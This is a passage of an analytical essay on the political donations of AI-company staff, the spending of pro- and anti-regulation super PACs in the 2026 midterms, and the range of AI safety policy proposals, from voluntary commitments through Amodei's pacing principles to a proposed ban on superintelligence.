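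The tally also seems to omit some of the largest gifts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports candidates of both parties (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, July 2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) dates the gift to 4 May, within the quarter. But the tally shows only about $296,000 going to recipients tied to neither party, and the more than $275,000 that AnthroPAC received would account for nearly all of that.

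The Stochastic Parrot, an automated site that compares news reports with public records, also lists June gifts to Public First of $999,900 from Peter Lofgren and $500,000 from Shauna Kravec, both members of Anthropic's technical staff. Adding these two gifts and Amodei's to the tally raises the total to about $4.1 million. The Democratic share then falls from 69% to 27% and the Republican share from 13% to 5%, so most of the money is neither Democratic nor Republican. An automated site's reading of the filings deserves some caution, but adding Amodei's gift alone would lower the Democratic share to about 42%.

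Bloomberg Government reported that Anthropic formed the political action committee AnthroPAC on 3 April 2026 to support candidates from both parties with voluntary contributions from staff. In its first quarter, the committee gave 55% of its donations to Republicans and 45% to Democrats, according to a count by Politico reporter Jacob Wendler quoted in The Western Journal. Company committees commonly give to both parties to stay on good terms with whoever holds power, so the split is better evidence of Anthropic's lobbying strategy than of its employees' opinions.

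Staff at AI firms leaned Democratic before Anthropic existed. AI Futures' *Political Views of Employees of AI Companies* examined donations in the 2016 and 2018 election cycles by employees of the thousand largest American corporations. It classed 31 technology companies with many AI patents as AI firms, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Facebook. The typical donor at an AI firm gave Democrats 78% of their donations to the two major parties, compared with 59% at the other corporations. Each donor counts equally in these figures, so the 78% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 84%, which large donors dominate. Still, the study suggests that most of the Democratic lean at Anthropic is common to big technology companies and that AI safety isn't needed to explain it.

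None of these tallies isolates safety researchers. Frontier developers also employ salespeople, lawyers, and engineers who make models faster, and many donors give their occupation only as "member of technical staff". Transformer found that many of the largest OpenAI donors seemed to work on safety. It also found gifts to Bores and Wiener from people at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, but did not publish a party breakdown for safety researchers as a group.

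### The 99.8% claim

In November 2026 Anthropic went public, making its founders and many of its employees rich. In the New York Post opinion piece *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems*, Moynihan (2026) predicted that much of the money would go to Democrats and far-left causes. As evidence, she cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, that 99.8% of political donations by Anthropic's "board, founders and employees" had gone to Democrats.

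The percentage does not match the donation records of the company's staff, who gave about $208,000 to Republicans from April to June alone, according to the tally for that quarter. For that to be at most 0.2% of all donations, the total would have to be above $100 million, but the Anthropic donations counted above come to about $5 million, even including those to Public First. So the analysis either missed some donations to Republicans or counted people who gave far more than the staff. It did include the board, whose members do not have to be employees.

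If the analysis counted such large donors, the employees may hardly have affected its result. Let $w$ be their share of the money, $e$ the Democratic share of what they gave, and $r$ the Democratic share of what everyone else gave. The overall Democratic share is then

$$D = we + (1-w)r.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the employees gave 1/200 of the money. In the second quarter, the Democratic share of the staff's party money was $e = 0.84$. With an overall Democratic share of $D = 0.998$, the share among all other donors, $r$, is about 0.999. If every employee had given only to Republicans ($e = 0$), the overall Democratic share would still have been 99.4%. So if the employees gave that little, the overall figure would not measure their politics.

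One very rich donor can also make a company's donations look Republican. Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk spent $446 million to help Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to Freedom Bunker's *Republicans Fear Anthropic’s IPO Will Create ‘200 George Soroses’* (2026). A tally of "xAI donors" that included him would be almost entirely Republican, but the few xAI employees who donated in the second quarter gave most of their $1,641 to Democrats.

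Which donors to count depends on the claim. A count of who funds the AI safety movement should include Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, although he does not work at Anthropic. But Moynihan's prediction is about the newly rich, meaning Anthropic's founders and staff. The 84% from the second quarter is the better figure for them, though it excludes money that went to neither party and covers only the small number who have donated so far.

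An 84 to 16 split in Democrats' favor would still give them a large financial advantage if the sums became large enough. Each of the seven co-founders stood to hold nearly $18 billion in stock, and Freedom Bunker quotes a source in the technology world who expected the sale to create "200 George Soroses", a reference to the financier who supports progressive causes. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which can include political advocacy but doesn't have to.

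### Party and issue

FEC records can be used to tally donations by party, but the tally is a poor guide to donors' motives in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a Manhattan seat that Democrats win easily. He had written New York's AI safety law, so a donor who cared about AI regulation had a reason to spend $500,000 on the race, while someone who only wanted more Democrats in Congress did not.

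Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation of AI, spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First's network spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost in June. Both groups' spending helped one Democrat against another, although the groups wanted opposite things.

This race accounts for much of the AI money in the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it (42%) for or against Bores. The Bores figure is slightly less than the sum of NDTV Profit's figures.

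OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's main funders. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reported that the top donors among his employees took the other side, giving hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. Party loyalty cannot explain a disagreement over which Democrat should win. A wish to help their employer is not a good explanation either, though some donors may have thought regulation would be good for OpenAI in the long run.

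Primary donations are still some evidence of party affiliation. A committed Republican who worried about AI would probably have looked for a Republican to support, and might have hesitated to send Bores the legal maximum. The staff's choice of races therefore fits the surveys, in which few respondents were conservative. But a dollar for Bores is weaker evidence of partisanship than a dollar for Kamala Harris, though the tallies weight them equally.

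### Public First Action and Leading the Future

The main group for stricter AI rules is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes its three political committees. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both.

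Paired committees, one Democratic and one Republican, let donors support AI regulation without favoring a party, and let each committee advertise in its own party's language. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave to both. Some of the network's spending seems inconsistent with critics' description of the movement as far-left. It supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. It also spent more than $1.6 million helping Valerie Foushee, a Democratic incumbent in North Carolina, defeat a challenger from her left, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

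Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policies it wanted "aren't partisan" and would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. These policies included transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and opposition to any federal law that would override state AI laws without putting stronger safeguards in their place. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence an election.

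That restriction has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a group's research and public education, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, and only the first $20 million had come from Anthropic by then.

The public cannot identify everyone who supplied the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gift, all of this money must have come from other donors, whose names are secret. The article called this ironic, since the group's first policy demand is transparency from AI companies. The super PACs' largest publicly named individual donor at that time was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave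 $500,000. He told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard" and that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Without the other names, outsiders cannot tell whether the group's money comes from a few effective altruists, a broad set of worried people, or companies with something to gain.

Leading the Future is more open about its donors, although its own nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the super PAC $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, an investor in OpenAI, gave $50 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and favors a single national standard. The Brockmans later withdrew a pledge of another $25 million.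 NDTV Profit connects the withdrawal with protests by OpenAI employees after Bores's defeat.

OpenAI gave nothing to either side, though Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told staff in a memo that the company would not make donations like Anthropic's anytime soon. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI was not giving to political committees or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

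Totals for these groups are easy to inflate. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that Leading the Future had raised nearly $76 million by mid-October and had passed $47 million of it to other committees. Adding that transfer to those committees' advertising spending would count the same money twice. According to figures reported after the election, which avoid this error, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Anthropic had justified its gift in February partly by citing the "vast resources" of groups that opposed regulation, but by November the safety side had spent at least as much as its main opponent.

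Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, including Wiener, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it spent much of its money in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

The advertisements rarely reveal what the donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. Another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

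Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two camps as one. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to allied super PACs and nonprofits, and compares their method with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which also supported friendly candidates in both parties. Public First's paired committees are likewise evidence against a partisan motive, but a company that wanted favorable rules from whoever won would also give to both parties.

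### The founders and the company

The evidence of partisanship is stronger at the top of Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei have given almost exclusively to Democrats, and that both gave the maximum to Joe Biden's campaign in 2020 and Kamala Harris's in 2024. Both candidates ran against Donald Trump in general elections where AI policy was a minor subject, so partisanship is the natural explanation. The other five co-founders each gave thousands of dollars to AnthroPAC in 2026.

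One of those five, Tom Brown, has also become a Republican donor. Shultz found only three earlier federal gifts from Brown, all to Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a congressional candidate in Virginia in 2021, and $2,900 in 2022 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon candidate whom wealthy effective altruists supported. In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. His wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April.

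Shultz considers this a rebranding for the company's benefit, and the timing supports him. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February, Anthropic had sued in March, and Amodei met senior White House officials in mid-April. Brown was meanwhile becoming the company's main go-between with the administration. But people do change their politics, and three small gifts over six years were weak evidence of what Brown believed. If Shultz is right, Brown's donations should not count as evidence of political diversity among Anthropic's founders.

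Anthropic's own largest known party gifts, by contrast, went to Democrats. Days before the November election, the company gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy (2026), which cited a New York Post story about a state filing. The state party received $525,000, a statewide turnout group $150,000, and five county organizations $45,000 each. A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot" and defeat a ballot measure that Trump supported.

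This money helped the Democratic Party as a whole, rather than one Democrat over another because of AI, and a tally of federal donations would miss it. The motive may have been commercial, since Democrats dominate the legislature in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, and companies often give to the party in power. But the same motive would explain the company's approaches to Republicans in Washington, so critics can cite the gift as evidence that Anthropic is either partisan or opportunistic.

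## What the field works on and which rules it asks for

Critics who say the movement "mainly" wants regulation could mean that its members spend most of their time on policy, or that regulation is what they most want from the rest of society. The first claim is probably wrong, since somewhat more than half of people who work on AI safety seem to do technical research. The second is harder to judge because the demands range from publishing a safety plan to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and people who support one often oppose another.

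### People and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. About 600 did technical work at 67 organizations, and 500 did non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, at 49. For 2022, the author had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% in three years.

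Some of this rise comes from a change in method, since the newer count includes more organizations. The author also fitted growth trends to the new data, which show technical staff growing by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Working back from 2025 at those rates gives a non-technical share for 2022 of

$$\frac{500/1.30^3}{500/1.30^3+600/1.21^3}\approx\frac{228}{228+339}\approx 40\%.$$

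These trends also have a flaw, because the author assumed that every organization had its 2025 headcount from the year it opened. But the policy side grew faster on either comparison. The author also found that the number of researchers listing AI governance as a field on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

Readers also disputed the totals. The author had checked each organization's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made an intuitive guess. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the author had estimated 30. Another was surprised by how few researchers the author had found at Anthropic and DeepMind, and the author replied that the method misses employees who work on safety only part of the time. The author also overcounted by listing the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

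Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of technical workers might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count. If so, there were 900 to 1,200 technical workers, and the non-technical share was between 29% and 36%, if the count of 500 non-technical workers is right. Most of the people whose inclusion is disputed work at companies, so a critic who counts only nonprofits will find a more political field than one who includes company researchers.

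In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work from teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If they all stay there, Anthropic alone will have increased the 2025 technical total by more than a sixth.

Money is harder to divide between technical work and policy, because grant databases leave out what companies spend on their own safety staff and headcounts leave out what donors spend on advertisements. Suppose every worker costs $200,000 a year. The 600 technical workers would then cost $120 million and the 500 others $100 million. Public First, the super PAC network for stricter AI rules, also spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms, which would bring the policy side to about $163 million, or 58% of the total. This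 estimate mixes two years and ignores the cost of computing, which is much higher for technical work. Still, most of the field's money could go to policy and politics in an election year even if most of its people do research.

The two kinds of work also depend on each other. A law that makes companies test their models for dangerous abilities achieves little without good tests, which technical researchers have to design. METR's evaluators run experiments on AI models, and Amodei gives METR as an example of the outsiders he wants governments to bring into every frontier developer.

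### From promises to prohibitions

The measures that people in the field have proposed differ in how much power they give to the state. The table lists them roughly in order, from least state power to most.

| Measure | What a company would have to do | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep its own promises | Nothing |
| Transparency laws | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Fine it |
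| Mandatory audits | Let outsiders test its models and check its practices | Fine it, or act on the results |
| Liability | Pay for the harm it causes | Award damages in court after the harm |
| Power to block, or licensing | Satisfy officials that a model is safe enough | Stop its training, use or release |
| Conditional slowdown | Wait when abilities outrun safeguards | Set or enforce the pace |
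| Ban or treaty | Never build certain systems | Shut them down and prosecute |

All of these except the first are regulation. But a critic can oppose one of the lower rows without opposing the ones above it. For example, someone can support fines for hiding an accident without supporting a licensing agency.

### Promises and transparency laws

Many experts agreed on what a careful AI company should do before any law required it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in 2023 to judge 50 practices. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let third parties audit it. The researchers chose whom to invite, which may explain part of this near-unanimity. They also asked what companies should do, so the answers don't show whether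 the experts wanted governments to require these practices.

Amodei still places much of his trust in companies setting an example. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices because customers, journalists and job candidates reward them. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward.

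One recent promise spread this way. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, with desks, badges and company laptops (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same (Singh, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, 2026). But by the end of November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that neither company was giving evaluators everything it had promised, partly because both had trade secrets to protect (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

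The Trump administration, too, has preferred voluntary commitments. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

Three states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but will also require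 annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic supported all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The most prominent opponents of SB 53 were people such as David Sacks, who feared it would hurt start-ups. People in the field who criticize such laws usually say they are weak, because a company can publish a dangerous plan and still comply.

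For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework separate from the safety policy it already had. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another that it means. He still wants risk reports, because those from Anthropic and OpenAI have often contained embarrassing and alarming facts, but he worries that xAI or Meta could write one that satisfies a regulator and reveals very little.

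### Audits and the power to block

Amodei's demands grew during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* still advised advocates to ask for "limited rules" until there was evidence to support stronger ones, and warned that extreme measures would provoke a backlash. By June, he thought transparency was no longer enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic published a detailed framework for federal regulation with the essay. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had upset the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

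The June framework would apply to a developer only if it trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Such a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Qualified outsiders would test its models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

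These thresholds spare small companies, but if training a dangerous model becomes cheap, a small company could build one without reaching them. Anthropic expects the necessary computing power to fall, so it proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually basing them on what a model can do.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News gives the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
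2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has approved, would test models and audit companies. Under a clear procedure, officials could block the release, internal use or training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the agency could extend the wait.
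5. Officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safety and security.

The first principle covers models that a rule about public releases would miss. The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that in the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable model that it had not yet released. Auditors would also check security. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Amodei wants them to stage cyberattacks to see whether a thief could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

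If officials do nothing, a company could apparently go ahead under the second principle, but under a licensing system it would have to wait until the agency agreed. An overworked agency would therefore let models through under the second principle and hold them up under licensing, even if both laws had the same safety standard. Amodei's comparison in June with aircraft, which must pass inspection before they fly, suggests something closer to licensing, so a bill based on his essays could take either approach.

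Some safety researchers distrust having a regulator judge models one at a time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably tell whether a given model will become dangerous, so the regulator will approve some models that it should not. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their fear of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerously under a stamp of approval. Sacks also uses the phrase "regulatory capture", but his worry is that the rules would stop too many companies rather than too few.

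Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the nonprofit LawAI, agrees with many of the five principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company had put its influence behind only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. That draft would have overridden some state AI laws and kept the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock goes too far when he says that everything in Anthropic's lobbying record is consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible, since the company supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But none of those laws limits how fast a company can develop AI, so the record gives little support to Amodei's claim that he wants such a limit.

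The November essay contradicts the October draft on state law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas.

### Liability

Amodei also wants to keep ordinary fault-based liability, under which a company that fails to take reasonable care should pay for the harm it causes, even if it has obeyed every AI regulation. He does not ask for strict liability, which would make the company pay even if it had been careful.

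A lawsuit needs no new agency, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them without anyone telling it how. Someone who distrusts regulators might therefore prefer liability to everything below it in the table. Both Amodei and Mowshowitz think it is necessary but too weak on its own, and Mowshowitz's explanation is that "the incentives do not line up". The arithmetic of a very large accident is one reason why they might not. If $p$ is the probability of an accident, $H$ the harm and $W$ everything the company owns, its expected payment is at most

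$$p \times \min(H, W).$$

Amodei has warned of a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion in damage could pay only a tenth of it. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. So the more seriously someone takes existential risk, the less they can rely on liability and the more they will want rules that apply before the harm occurs.

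### The appeal to "pace" AI

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the request in *Pacing the Frontier* was milder than its reputation suggests.

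A copy of the site shows 1,171 signers. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. Even the lowest count exceeds the estimated size of the entire AI safety field in 2025, and most of that field does not work at frontier developers, so many signers must have main jobs outside safety. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and four of his co-founders. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

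The signers' comments, summarized by The Decoder, show how little some of them had agreed to. OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling or excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he feared a panicked reaction to a crisis even more. All three signed an appeal to the government, but it would be misleading to count them as people who "want regulation".

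Mowshowitz admired the statement's wording because people could sign it without thinking that it was time to slow down, and without accepting any particular view of extinction. Because a signature is compatible with so many views, the statement is politically effective but a poor measure of what its signers believe.

### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Six weeks later Amodei did ask companies to slow down. In January he had thought that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He gives two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was playing a growing part in building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face incident convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with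 similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei suggested that the government could grant waivers, according to the Associated Press. Someone who wants a slowdown but distrusts regulators can therefore still need the government to make it legal.

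The essay also explains why he rejected a pause in 2023. He thought researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, since the models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By this reasoning, even someone who fears catastrophe could consider an early pause a waste. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

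The waiting period in his fourth principle is his most concrete proposal for slowing down. Let $T$ be the number of days that a company takes to build a successor with the help of its newest model, and let $w$ be the wait. If each generation depends on the one before, the company can produce at most

$$N=\frac{365}{T+w}$$

generations a year. The values of $T$ here are invented. If a company needs 180 days, a wait of 75 days reduces the number from about 2 a year to 1.4. If AI has cut the time to 30 days, the same wait reduces it from about 12 to 3.5. Even if the work took no time at all, there could be no more than five generations a year. The rule therefore has its greatest effect in the situation that Amodei fears, when AI does most of the research.

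But the formula puts no limit on how much better each generation can be. The wait also seems to restrict only the newest model, so researchers could keep working with older ones in the meantime, which would shorten the real delay. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told the news site TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

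Anthropic began testing a version of the rule on itself, with a 14-day wait. In the example with $T=30$, the wait would still allow about eight generations a year. The company also moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident caused the delay. The company chose to accept this delay, but it is short compared with the year or two that he says would make a real difference.

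OpenAI took a similar position on the same day. Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and that companies should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of ability. Deutscher reports that OpenAI, too, had delayed its next flagship model.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The most severe proposal comes from two politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements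 to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

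How much the bill would ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition in the summary covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, in Common Dreams, gives the first definition more narrowly, as AI that exceeds humans across most domains. A model that equals a typical professional at many kinds of office work might meet the summary's definition but not the narrower one. Under the broader definition, the permanent ban could apply to systems that companies already sell or will sell soon, and an official would have wide discretion in deciding whether it does.

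Some employees at AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in existential catastrophe. The bill would badly hurt both of their employers.

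Trump rejected the idea the day before Sanders presented it to the press. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats take over both chambers in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Trump can still veto what they pass.

Amodei opposes a ban or a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country stopped under a treaty that inspectors could enforce. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. If he would, he and Sanders disagree about whether such a pause is feasible. Otherwise, they disagree about whether superintelligence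 is too dangerous to build at all, which better inspections could not settle.

### How many researchers want a pause

In AE Studio's 2024 survey, over 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. There are doubts about that sample, and support was lower among published researchers, so the safer conclusion is that technical researchers were divided, and that more of them probably favored a slowdown than opposed it.

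That is still remarkable support for a measure that would slow the industry many of them work in or study. But a person can want a slowdown without wanting a law, for example if they hope companies will agree to slow down. The answers also date from two years before the Hugging Face incident, which helped change Amodei's mind and may have changed others'.

### Who mainly wants regulation

Technical researchers work on experiments and theory, so the claim that they mainly seek regulation is wrong about their work. It is partly right about their opinions, because many of them would welcome a slowdown, and an effective one would probably need government help. Some also oppose the proposed rules, as Westover and Sheffield do, because they think the wrong rules would make a dangerous race look respectable.

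Policy researchers and lobbyists do mainly seek regulation, but they do so because it is their job. Someone who studies AI law will propose AI laws whether they fear extinction or simply want influence.

Campaigners fit the critics' description best. Groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI exist to change what governments do, and they have allies well outside the field. They and the Future of Life Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside a teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies. A critic can fairly call this a political movement, though the range of allies makes it harder to place on one political side.

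The claim that the movement mainly seeks regulation fits effective altruists and rationalists less well. Most LessWrong users do not work in AI, and they have little faith in government. Their communities supplied many of the arguments for regulating AI, but people who read those arguments do not necessarily lobby for regulation.

Safety staff at the frontier developers have backed measures of very different strength. The Decoder reports that Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, signed the July appeal, which asked only for preparation. Cerón Uribe supported a ban. The executives of these companies have now asked for binding rules, though most of what the companies do is build and sell AI. Bullock has proposed a test of how much Amodei wants those rules. Someone would write the strong federal bill that the November essay describes, and Anthropic would then say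 publicly whether it supports the bill.

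## Whether political leaning explains the policy goals

There is only limited evidence that many AI safety researchers want governments to restrain AI companies because of their politics. The suspicion is reasonable, since these researchers lean left and the American left is friendlier to regulation in general. Leaning left probably makes people somewhat more willing to accept AI rules, but fear of AI seems to matter more, and one of the most severe proposals came from a conservative.

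### Three causal paths

A mostly left-leaning field could come to favor regulation in at least three ways.

- **Ideology.** People who already think government should restrain business apply that view to AI.
- **Belief in the risk.** People who expect a catastrophe want rules to prevent it, whatever their politics.
- **Shared background.** Young, highly educated people in places like Berkeley and Oxford are more likely to lean left and also more likely to hear about AI safety. Their politics then accompany their policy goals without causing them.

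These paths can combine. Ideology may affect whom people trust about AI's dangers, and the beliefs they form as a result may raise their support for rules. Support for rules can also affect political leaning, because someone who wants AI rules may move toward whichever party offers them.

To separate the paths, a pollster would have to ask the same researchers about their politics, their estimate of the risk, their background and the rules they favor. The simplest model of the answers is

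$$R = a + bL + cB + dX + e,$$

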